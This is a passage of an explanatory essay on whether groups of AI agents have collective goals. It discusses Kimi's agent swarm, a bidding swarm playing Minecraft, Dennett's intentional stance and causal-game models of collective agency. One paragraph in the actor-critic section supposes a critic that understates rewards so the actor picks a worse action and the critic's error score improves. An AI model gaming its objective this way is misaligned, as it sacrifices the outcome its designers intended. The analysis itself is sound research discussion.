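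The measure ignores total computing, whereas the cost reward in E3-Orch counts what the executors spend. Moonshot's swarm should thus learn to save time and Liu's team of agents to save money, because their designers chose to count different things. Moonshot's researchers also designed the training tasks, writing problems that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many sources at once. They did not tell the model to work in parallel, but they chose tasks where doing so helped.

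The swarm scored 78.4 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, against 60.6 for the same model working alone. But a lone agent's record of its work eventually outgrows what the model can take in, and when the researchers let the lone agent discard old material, it scored 74.9, which cut the gap from 17.8 points to 3.5. On WideSearch, which asks for many separate facts, the swarm scored 79.0 against 72.7. The gain in speed is larger. According to Kimi's website, a swarm can use up to 100 subagents and finish up to 4.5 times faster than one agent.

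Outsiders cannot check which part of the method produced these gains. Moonshot's account of the reward gives no values for λ₁ and λ₂ and no formula for the parallel term. Zhang concludes that the public material is not enough to reproduce the training, because it lacks details of the optimiser and the data, as well as ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed even less about their multi-agent products, and according to Zhang, neither has said whether it trains its agents to coordinate.

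The group's reward may still affect the subagents even if they are frozen during training. Moonshot trains the lead agent first with small subagents and then with larger ones, and doesn't mention a later stage in which the subagents learn too. But in the tests, the subagents that the lead agent created were also based on K2.5. If they run on the finished model, every member of the swarm has the parameters that the group's reward changed, although those parameters changed only through decisions made in the lead role. Something the model learned as a leader could then also affect how it behaves as a subagent, and group training would have produced like-minded members.

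### Agents that bid for work

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no lead agent. In the main test, three small models with separate parameters play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The Logger specialises in wood, the Miner in stone and metal, and the Smith in crafting. They start with nothing and try to make an iron pickaxe, which takes a long chain of steps. Before each turn, every agent bids between 0 and 1 for the right to act. The highest bidder gives the next instruction to a separate program that controls the character in the game.

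The bids also divide the reward. An agent that wins with a bid of *b* keeps a share 1 − *b* of the reward that reaches it and passes the rest back to the agent that acted before it. Suppose the Logger, the Miner and the Smith act in that order with bids of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the group earns 10 points when the Smith finishes. The Smith keeps 2 points and passes back 8. The Miner keeps 4 of those and passes back 4. The Logger keeps 2, and the last 2 points go to no one because nobody acted before the Logger. Each agent's share becomes the training signal for what it did on that turn. Bidding high therefore helps an agent win the turn but leaves it a smaller share, and agents that did useful work early receive some of the reward.

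The program trains the agents to bid in a different way. It takes a turn that at least two agents bid for and rewinds the game to that moment. It makes the winner bid again, up to three times, until its bid falls below the runner-up's. The runner-up then acts, and the game runs to its end. The program compares the total reward that followed in each version and makes the bid from the better version more likely in future. Because the score is the whole group's reward, the Logger can learn to bid low when the group does better if another agent acts, even if the Logger earns nothing by doing so. This training uses the group's result to change every member's parameters.

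The researchers compared the swarm with a single model trained with the same amount of computing. On new problems in Minecraft, the swarm averaged 41.5 points and the single model 20.3. Similar swarms scored 1.23 against 0.52 at following a route through a simulated building, and answered 21 per cent of research questions correctly against 9 per cent. A swarm of three specialists differs from one generalist in more than its bidding, so comparisons within the swarm are more informative about the bidding. When Xu and colleagues made the trained agents take turns instead of bidding, the Minecraft score fell to 23.8. The better of two other published coordination methods reached 25.4.

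They also paired trained and untrained versions of the two skills:

| Average Minecraft score | Untrained actions | Trained actions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained bidding | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Trained bidding | 21.5 | 41.5 |

Training the bidding alone adds about 6 points and training the actions alone adds about 12, but training both adds 26. The standard errors are between 4 and 6 points, so the size of the extra gain is uncertain. Some extra gain makes sense, though, because knowing when to hand over to the Miner helps little if the Miner cannot mine. Late in the game, the Logger's share of turns also fell from about 80 per cent before reinforcement learning to 45 per cent after it, while the Miner's rose from about 10 to 40 per cent.

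The swarm also kept working when agents dropped out. Xu and colleagues made groups of up to twelve by copying the three trained agents, then made agents unavailable at random. When each agent had a 90 per cent chance of being unavailable, the group of twelve still averaged about 33 points, against 19 for the group of three. Much of this difference may arise because a larger group is less likely to lose every agent at once. If agents drop out independently, all three are missing 73 per cent of the time, and all twelve only 28 per cent. The test shows that the swarm does not depend on any one agent, because each has copies, but not what happens when it loses a whole role, such as every Miner.

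Defenders of the view that a group's goal belongs to its designers, lead agent or members can still point to the designers' influence on this system. Xu and colleagues chose the three roles and trained each model on examples of its own role before any bidding began. In the navigation task, they also restricted what each agent could do, so that one turned, one moved forward and one decided when to stop. They also supplied the reward, which defined the outcome to be reached. But neither they nor any lead agent decided which agent should act when.

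### Selection on whole colonies

Ant colonies acquired their rules in a comparable way. Most worker ants leave no offspring, so a gene that makes scouts use a lower quorum in danger spreads mainly if it helps the queen produce more new queens and males. Biologists disagree about whether to call this selection between colonies or selection on genes that relatives share. Either way, the colony's success affects which inherited rules survive, and the workers that carry those rules need not represent the colony's interests at all.

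The market-based scheme comes closest to this, because the group's result affects every member's parameters and nobody is in charge. Its bidding rule is the most similar part, since the program judges a bid by what the whole group earned afterwards. Its division of credit is less similar, since natural selection does not reward a scout for one useful tandem run. The agents also have separate parameters, whereas the workers in a colony are usually close relatives with much the same genes. Kimi's swarm is more like a colony in that respect, if its lead agent and subagents do run on one set of parameters. E3-Orch has no counterpart among the ants, because the team's success changes only one member.

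Because of these differences, a learned goal should be stored in different places in the two systems. In E3-Orch it should be in the lead agent's parameters, because training never changed the executors. Testing the lead agent with a variety of executors should therefore reveal the goal, and testing the executors alone should reveal nothing new. The lead agent's success with GPT-5-mini fits this prediction. In Kimi's case, a tendency taught by the group's reward should be in K2.5 itself, so it might appear when the model works as a subagent or alone. Testers could look for it by comparing the model's behavior on non-swarm tasks before and after swarm training, but Moonshot has not published such a comparison.

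Testing the members one at a time should be least informative for the market-based swarm, because a Logger's bids make sense only in relation to the bids and skills of the others. Replacing the Miner with an equally skilled one from a separately trained swarm should hurt the group if the goal is spread across the members, but not if the agents have only learned skills that any team could use.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a swarm to make iron pickaxes, then continued its training with a new reward, first for making torches and, separately, for making stone bricks. The swarm scored about 35 and 38 points on these tasks, while a single model that had also been trained on pickaxes scored 17 and 19 after the same amount of additional computing. The swarm's stronger starting position may explain part of the difference, but its agents do not seem to have become fixed on pickaxes.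 They probably carried over a mixture of skill and a way of sharing out work, while the researchers set the new aim through the reward.

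## The view that a goal is part of the observer's description

Defenders of the first two views agree that a group's goal is located somewhere but disagree about where. On a third view, a goal is part of a description of a system, and people are justified in using that description when it predicts what the system will do.

The idea comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting behaviour. Taking the physical stance means reasoning from a thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing works as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what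 it ought to want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A chess player who has never seen a chess program's code can still predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way.

He denies that this makes goals a matter of taste. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it predicts well is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and so foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. But unless they also see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern.

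The stance makes no assumption about what a thing consists of, so an observer can apply it to a group as easily as to a member. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends only on its current state and how many of its neighbours are on. In principle, a huge arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. Someone who knew this could predict its next move from the position on the board, while someone working cell by cell would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction from the board works even though no single cell plays chess.

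The same reasoning applies to ants. A biologist who says that a colony is looking for a dark cavity can predict where the colony will be tomorrow without following any ant. If an equally simple account of the individual ants predicted the colony's location better, the biologist should switch to that account.

### Tests of behaviour and tests of internal states

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they examine two kinds of test and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

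The first kind is based on behaviour. The tester draws a causal diagram containing an agent's choices, its environment and a utility function. The agent is goal-directed to the extent that its choices are what one would expect if it were maximising that function. In the usual example, a mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze scores high for the goal of getting cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random scores zero.

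This approach assumes that the tester can separate wanting something from being able to get it. If the maze contains no cheese, every route does equally well, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. The published measure is zero when an agent cannot affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that which cases those are depends partly on how the tester models the situation. The approach also assumes that the tester can state the goal precisely, but the mouse may want cheese, that particular piece, or only to stop being hungry.

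A third assumption is that nothing in the mouse's environment makes choices in response to it. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore add a second mouse. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other does, and they choose at the same moment. Each choice now depends on the other, so the diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. Game theory offers alternatives, but the tester must first decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing. This is a particular problem for research on groups, because the tester often wants to find out whether the members share an aim. If the mice are competing and one walks away from the cheese, the other must work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations also grow exponentially with the number of possible choices.

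In the second kind of test, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to recognise from a network's internal states whether the network is pursuing a goal. This assumes that a goal has a recognisable form in those states. Rajcic and Søgaard object that two networks may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. Part of the goal may also lie outside the network. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be seeking cheese, although nothing inside it represents cheese as such.

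They also tried this with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. They gave the networks' weights to a probe that had to identify which task each network had learned, and it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the tasks differed only in the artificial data the networks had to sort, which is a very limited kind of goal. The probe also read raw weights, whereas the work they criticise used activations, the values a network computes as it runs.

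Several of the other arguments also don't establish the conclusion. The example of the two mice shows that an exact calculation can require too much computation, but the mice may still have goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard write that absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence. If the tester cannot tell whether a mouse wants any cheese or one particular piece, swapping the pieces might settle it.

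The main argument is Dennett's. If researchers may attribute a goal to a system because doing so predicts its behavior well, then several attributions can be justified at once. A score for goal-directedness therefore shows how well a particular model fits a system, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that it cannot reveal an objective property of the system. One can accept this and still think that the fit is objective, just as whether a key fits a lock is a matter of fact even though it depends on both of them.

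Rajcic and Søgaard propose simulations for systems of many agents. Researchers would put the agents in a controlled environment, vary the conditions, and watch for features such as persistence or sensitivity to norms, without first assuming that any agent has a goal inside it. They acknowledge that a simulation may not resemble real use, and that how people use agents keeps changing. Whoever reads the results also has to say what the agents are persisting in, and that choice raises the same questions as before.

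### One pipeline, two boundaries

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) break agency into four properties. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. They argue that judging any of these properties requires first making a choice, such as whether to count a person's walking stick as part of the person or part of the environment. Together, the four choices make up a *reference frame*, and a system that is an agent in one frame may not be in another.

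The contract pipeline, with its extractor, writer and checker, illustrates this. Suppose a short program reruns the pipeline whenever the checker rejects a summary. Suppose also that the extractor makes a mistake in 10 per cent of runs, independently each time, and that the writer and checker add none. The checker catches nine mistakes in ten and never rejects a correct summary.

If an observer draws the boundary around the three model calls, the system takes in a contract, returns a summary with a verdict, and stops. One summary in ten is wrong, and the system does nothing about it, so it is not goal-directed. If the observer includes the short program, the system keeps trying until the checker approves, and only about 1.1 per cent of the summaries it releases are wrong. This larger system reaches the same outcome by different routes, which makes it goal-directed, although the computer does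 the same thing in both cases.

Abel and his co-authors anticipate the objection that these are simply two systems, so the larger one can naturally do more. They say their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone. Even with the wider boundary, the pipeline could be trying to match the contract or trying to get the checker's approval. The two descriptions agree on nearly 99 contracts in 100 and differ on the rest, where the checker has missed a mistake and the pipeline stops anyway.

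Abel and his co-authors call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A customer who only receives the finished summaries has good reason to draw the wider boundary, as does an engineer tracing the mistakes to draw a narrower one. Their argument is also purely philosophical so far, and they leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame to later work.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

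The choice of goal raises a more serious problem, because an observer can describe anything, even a rock, as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. No action is worse than any other for such an agent, so whatever it does is optimal, and no behaviour can contradict the description. Abel and his co-authors take this point from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour.

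An observer can also choose a goal to fit the behaviour. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could correctly predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system only by how it responds to its inputs. An observer credits the system with beliefs about its environment and with the goal of making some event happen at least once. The paper proves that any deterministic behaviour, meaning one that always responds in the same way to the same history, is the single best way to pursue some goal of this kind, given suitable beliefs. To show this, the observer credits the system with the belief that doing anything else would end all chance of success. For example, the observer could credit a vending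 machine with the belief that it will fail for good unless it releases a drink for every coin.

Finding a goal that fits a group of AI agents is therefore not evidence that the group has one. Some goal would also fit a set of unrelated programs on one server, provided that together they behaved deterministically.

### Better and worse descriptions

The usual reply is that some goals predict behavior better than others, and neither kind of trivial goal predicts well. Indifference is compatible with any behavior, so it predicts nothing, and some formal definitions exclude it by rule. The tailored goal predicts only what the observer already knew, which is why Dennett dismisses the lectern's supposed goal.

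In *Real Patterns*, Dennett restates this in terms of length. A picture might have 900 dots in ten rows, with blocks of ten black dots alternating with blocks of ten white ones. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, the sender can instead state the rule and list the nine exceptions, which takes about ten bits each, or 90 for the list. If the colours are random, no rule shortens the message. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full record. A tailored goal is no shorter, because it has to list everything the system does. The statement that an agent is looking for a missing file is short, and it also covers searches the observer hasn't yet seen.

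*Agents and Devices* (2018) gives a way to calculate the comparison. The observer considers two families of descriptions, one of agents that pursue goals and one of devices that merely turn inputs into outputs, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each with every new observation. If both start out equally likely, and the agent descriptions give each of ten moves a probability of 0.8 while the device descriptions give each 0.5, the agent family ends up about 110 times as likely. A goal tailored to the behaviour gains little, because it is one of a vast number of possible goals and starts with a tiny share of the probability. The result still depends on which agents and devices the observer included. The framework of McGregor and his co-authors lacks such a comparison, which they call a crucial gap.

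*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter test, the unity condition. A goal explains an animal's behaviour if no single mechanism covers the same range of cases. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many signals, and probably nothing in its chemistry is common to just those cases. A simple thermostat would fail the test, because one mechanism accounts for all its switching. The contract pipeline would fail too, since "run again until the checker approves" covers everything it does. Even an ant colony's choice of nest might not pass, if a threshold rule and recruitment account for most of it.

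A description that has predicted well so far may also fail when conditions change. An observer who had watched the pipeline only with its usual checker might reasonably say that it aims to match the contract. If the engineer then installed a checker that approved everything, the pipeline would release the 10 per cent of summaries that are wrong instead of trying them again. An observer who had described the pipeline as seeking approval would have predicted this.

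### What still separates this view from the first

The third view comes close to the first once its defenders accept that some descriptions are objectively better than others. List thinks a group's goal is real if explanations require it, and Dennett thinks a goal is real if it captures a pattern. Both would accept that a group can have a goal that none of its members has.

List and Dennett disagree about what a group must contain to have a goal. List requires internal states that serve as the group's beliefs and goals, while Dennett starts from successful prediction and looks for such states afterwards. Consider a population of shopping agents that has no common record of its aims, but whose behaviour is predicted better by a group goal than by the agents' separate goals. That population could have a goal on Dennett's account but not on List's.

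The views also differ over whether there is always one right answer. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. They mostly predict the same behavior, but sometimes disagree, for instance over whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is sometimes wrong and treats the errors as noise. If both predict equally well in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. Two engineers could disagree in the same way about a swarm, one treating it as a single agent and the other as a lead agent with helpers. The first two views imply that at least one of the engineers is wrong.

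Such ties should become rarer as systems become more complex. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about temperature. A system with many ways of sensing and acting fits far fewer rival interpretations. An ensemble that returns the most common of twenty answers is more like the thermostat, because its counting program works the same way for spelling as for arithmetic. A swarm that searches the web, runs code and revises its plans is harder to reinterpret.

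*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. The paper proposes three ordered classes of information processing and reserves genuine agency for systems capable of the highest. This might remove some of the observer's choices, but somebody still has to say which system is doing the processing. For the contract pipeline, that means deciding whether the short program is part of the system.

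## Whether a claim about a group's goal can be tested

A claim that a group of agents is pursuing a goal implies a prediction about how the group would behave if its circumstances changed, and other people can test that prediction by changing them. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalize this idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent when treating its members' joint actions as the rational pursuit of one goal successfully predicts what the group does. Like the intentional stance, and unlike List and Pettit's account, this criterion does not consider the group's internal workings. An observer can propose a group and a goal, then check by calculation or experiment whether that goal predicts what the group does.

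### Causal games

They start from the causal game, a diagram of a situation in which some things happen by chance and others because an agent decides. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses similar diagrams to define single agents. In its example, a mouse starts on the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

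```
[direction] --> (position) --> <cheese>
```

Square brackets mark a decision, round brackets mark something that chance or physics determines, and angle brackets mark a payoff. An arrow means one thing directly affects another.

Each item in the diagram also has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value from the items pointing to it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for a decision is the agent's policy. One mechanism can depend on another. For example, the mouse at first does best by going right, which gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, its best policy is to go left.

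When there are several agents, each one's best policy can depend on the others', which creates a loop like the one that caused trouble with Rajcic and Søgaard's two mice. Causal games allow such loops among policies. A solution is any set of policies in which each is a rational response to the rest, and a game can have several. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a couple choosing between the opera and a football match. Both would rather go together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other the football. The game has three solutions: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each picks their own favourite two times in three, in which case they often miss each other. Any description of the couple as one agent would have to reproduce all three.

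### Agents and non-trivial agents

To test whether something is an agent, the observer first proposes a utility function for it. A decision counts as an agent with that utility function if its policy maximises expected utility whatever the mechanisms of everything else in the game. For example, a mouse on ice that is an agent seeking cheese must go right when the cheese is usually on the right, go left when it is usually on the left, and choose the direction opposite to the cheese if the ice is so slippery that the mouse mostly slides the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues contrast this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but would not have been bigger if the pipe were wider.

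*Best response* means choosing the policy that maximises expected utility, given everyone else's policies. The framework also accepts other standards of rationality, and the choice of standard matters.

Under this definition alone, even the rock is an agent, because it could be indifferent to every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but not a program that switches to an arbitrary new policy whenever something around it changes, because that program's behaviour varies and indifference is compatible with any variation. So the definition can test a claim about a goal only if the observer proposes a utility function that some behaviour would contradict.

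### Comparing two models of one group

The observer needs two models of the same system, a low-level one that includes every member and a high-level one that replaces several members with one agent. To connect them, the observer decides which low-level items each high-level item stands for, how to summarise their values, and how to translate a change in the low-level mechanisms into a change in the high-level ones.

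The observer can then make a prediction by two routes. One is to intervene in the low-level model, let the members respond, and summarise the result. The other is to translate the intervention, make it in the high-level model, and read off the result there. The high-level model is a valid *abstraction* if both routes give the same probabilities for every intervention that the observer has translated:

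summary(low-level result of the intervention) = high-level result of translated(intervention)

Suppose the low-level model has a thousand voters and the high-level model treats their country as a single agent. A government taxes the voters, they vote, and an economist records the winning policy. The economist also works out how the tax changes the country's preferences and predicts what a single agent with those preferences would choose. The high-level model passes if the prediction matches the winning policy for every tax, including no tax.

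A *strong* abstraction must also provide a low-level counterpart for every possible intervention on the high-level mechanisms. Without this requirement, an observer could pass the test by translating only a few harmless interventions.

### The actor and the critic

The paper's main example is actor–critic algorithms, a common family in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. The actor's payoff is the predicted reward for the action it chose. The critic's payoff is minus the square of the difference between that prediction and the actual reward, so it is higher when the prediction is closer.

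```
[critic's predictions] --> <actor's payoff> --> <critic's payoff>
                                   ^                           ^
                                   |                           |
                           [actor's action] --> (state) --> (reward)
```

The example comes from a puzzle that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised with Kenton's group in 2019. One plausible diagram of an actor–critic system treats only the critic as an agent. The usual rules for reading incentives from such diagrams then imply that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although in practice it tries to do so. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the correct diagram has two agents. They also suggested, without proof, that a coarser diagram with one agent, shaped like the mouse's game, was accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove this.

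A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the actor can take action A or action B, and the result is a good state or a bad state. Action A leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.7. The good state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. The expected reward from A is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and from B it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. An accurate critic predicts these two numbers, and the actor chooses B because the predicted reward for B is higher.

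An experimenter can now change the mechanisms and let both parts respond.

| | Critic's prediction for A | Critic's prediction for B | Actor's choice | Choice of one agent that maximises reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.26 | 0.66 | B | B |
| The two states swap their reward probabilities | 0.74 | 0.34 | A | A |
| A leads to the good state with probability 0.9, B with 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.42 | A | A |

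The last two columns agree whatever numbers are used, because the critic's predictions equal the expected rewards. An actor that compares the predictions therefore makes the same comparison as an agent that maximises reward.

Neither part maximises reward by itself. If the experimenter swaps the reward probabilities but freezes the critic at its old predictions, the actor still chooses B and earns 0.34 on average when it could have earned 0.74. The critic's payoff depends only on accuracy. When the critic predicts the expected reward *p*, its average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.19 for A and 0.22 for B. A therefore gives the critic a slightly better payoff, although it brings much less reward.

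This is a proved case of a pair with a goal that neither member has. The pair's designers intended it to maximise reward, so the example doesn't show a goal arising by accident. The proof also depends on three assumptions.

First, the high-level model leaves out the critic, so interventions on the critic have no counterpart in it and the test excludes them. Yet freezing the critic makes the prediction fail, as replacing the checker did in the contract pipeline. Treating the pair as one agent is therefore safe only if nobody tampers with the critic.

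Second, Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the critic predicts the reward for both actions correctly. Best response does not guarantee this, because the critic's payoff depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.26 for A but wrongly predicts 0.1 for B. The actor takes A, the mistake about B never lowers the critic's payoff, and neither can do better by changing its own policy alone. The pair earns 0.26 indefinitely. In practice, training procedures usually make the actor try both actions, which would expose the mistake.

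The third assumption is that each part takes the other's policy as given. A critic that could predict the actor's response would lower its average error from 0.22 to 0.19 by understating the reward for B, so that the actor took A. The pair would then be choosing the action with less reward.

### A shared goal is not enough

Agents with the same utility function do not automatically form a collective agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone. The pair therefore has two solutions under best response while the single agent has only one, so the pair cannot be abstracted as a single agent.

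It succeeds under a different standard, first-mover rationality, in which each agent chooses as if the other will see its choice and adapt. Each then picks 1. But if the critic in the actor–critic pair followed this standard, the pair would no longer be a collective agent, so more foresight among the members can either create a collective agent or destroy one.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents makes the opposite error. When a human and a robot share a payoff, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. They acknowledge the mistake and leave the correction to later work.

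### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Valid abstractions in the exact sense are probably rare outside simple examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also test how closely one agent can stand in for many. They simulate five countries with 99 to 412 citizens each, 1,000 in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total for all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens thus gain from some pollution at home and lose from pollution everywhere. An intervention, such as a tax or an advertising campaign, lowers each citizen's *a* by some amount.

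In the low-level model, all 1,000 citizens respond to one another until no one can do better by changing only their own choice. The high-level model has five agents, one for each country, whose utility functions have the same form as the citizens'. A neural network translates changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers trained it on 1,000 sampled interventions and tested it on 500 others. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels the countries would have chosen without the intervention.

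| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences and make or receive payments that give them a reason to be honest. The country then adopts the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. A sum of expressions of the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*² has the same form, with larger coefficients. The country therefore behaves like an agent with that summed utility function, apart from a small error that comes from the network's training. No single citizen has this goal, but anyone who knows the citizens' goals can calculate it.

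Under median voting, each country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. No formula guarantees that a country will then act like one agent with a utility function of this form. But a tax on many citizens tends to move the median vote smoothly, which probably makes the result easy for the network to learn.

Under the random dictator rule, each country draws one citizen by lot and follows that citizen's preferences. Suppose a country has two citizens, one who wants 2 units of pollution and one who wants 6. The country pursues a goal in any single draw, but the goal depends on the draw. A model that gives the country one fixed set of preferences might predict 4 and be wrong by 2 every time. The baseline errs for the same reason, so its error is also much larger under this rule than under the others. The five agents did even worse than the baseline in all five countries, probably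 because the network mistook some of the random variation in its training data for a pattern.

### How much the translation can hide

The median result is weaker evidence for collective agency than the figure of 88.6 per cent suggests. According to the paper's formula, each country in equilibrium chooses

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*

where α and δ are numbers that describe the country's preferences. The network may choose α afresh for every intervention. But for any pollution levels at all, setting α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*) for each country makes the formula produce exactly those levels. A flexible enough network could therefore match any voting rule under which the same taxes always lead to the same pollution, including a rule that set pollution by some absurd calculation. The comparison between the three rules thus mainly shows how predictable each rule is and how easily a network can learn it. For Vickrey–Clarke–Groves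 voting there is a separate proof that the country is an agent, but for median voting there isn't.

A stricter version would let α depend only on the taxes in the country itself. The model would then have to predict how that country responds when only its neighbours' taxes change, and it could fail. The researchers could also have compared the five agents with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any goals, because beating a baseline that ignores the taxes shows only that the taxes matter.

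Researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a simple algorithm is a valid abstraction of a neural network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm perfectly if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. They even got a perfect match for untrained language models, with random parameters, on a task of working out whom a sentence refers to. Allowing only simple translations, such as linear ones, prevents such matches, but the test may then miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way. They know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

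Their theorem concerns single networks, and the proof does not carry over directly to groups of agents. But Jørgensen and colleagues place no general limit on how an observer may translate interventions, because they think any limit has to come from the particular case. That freedom matters a great deal in the pollution study.

Researchers can also measure fit by recording how far the two routes to a prediction diverge for each intervention, as *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) does. This would show where a description of a group fails, but researchers would still have to choose the translation and the variables. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the observer leaves the real payoff out of a diagram, their procedure instead labels whatever leads directly to it as the payoff.

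### Members with fixed policies

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if the high-level model is a strong abstraction and two further conditions hold. The first is that every low-level item standing for the group's decision has a fixed mechanism, one that stays the same however the other mechanisms change. The second is that the summary never merges different observations, so whatever the members could tell apart is still distinct in the high-level model.

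The proof starts with any two settings of the group's surroundings in the high-level model. Because the abstraction is strong, each has a low-level counterpart. The members' policies are the same in both counterparts, so the members respond in the same way to the same observations. The summary keeps those observations distinct, so the group does too. A group whose response to the same observations never changes does not meet the definition of a non-trivial agent.

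An example shows why the summary must not merge observations. Suppose a team of customer-service agents always offers a refund for telephone complaints and never for email complaints. The high-level model records only that someone complained. If the share of complaints made by telephone rises from 20 to 80 per cent, so does the team's refund rate. The group would then appear more generous in the high-level model, although no agent has changed its policy.

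Most language-model agents appear to fit the theorem, because their parameters don't change while people use them. They can still adapt to what they have read earlier in a conversation. Jørgensen and colleagues do not apply the theorem to this case, so this answer is an inference from their definitions.

Whether the agent's mechanism is fixed depends on whether the conversation counts as something the agent observes or as part of its policy. Suppose a language-model agent faces the earlier choice between A and B. It tries each action many times and then repeats the one that brought more reward. It settles on B in the original game and on A after the reward probabilities are swapped. One observer could say that the agent has a single fixed policy, which takes in the whole conversation and repeats whatever has worked. Another could say that the agent's policy is the habit it ends up with, which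 changed when the rewards did.

Kenton and colleagues offer support for both. They write that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training stops, because it can no longer adapt, although the training process is an agent. But they classify humans as agents because people change their behaviour when they learn, for instance by being told, that their actions will have different consequences. One can also tell a language model that its actions will have different consequences.

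Even on the first description, the theorem rarely applies to a realistic group. If the agents' observations are the conversations, the high-level model has to keep every conversation distinct. But a useful summary of a market of shopping agents might record only prices and quantities, which would merge many different conversations, as the customer-service summary merged telephone calls and emails. A swarm that rewrites its lead agent's prompt between runs in response to changes in the task would also fail to meet the condition on fixed mechanisms.

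Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't distinguish a group that has its own goal from one that merely carries out its members' goals. This is because if every member's response to a given conversation is fixed, neither the group nor any of its members is a non-trivial agent.

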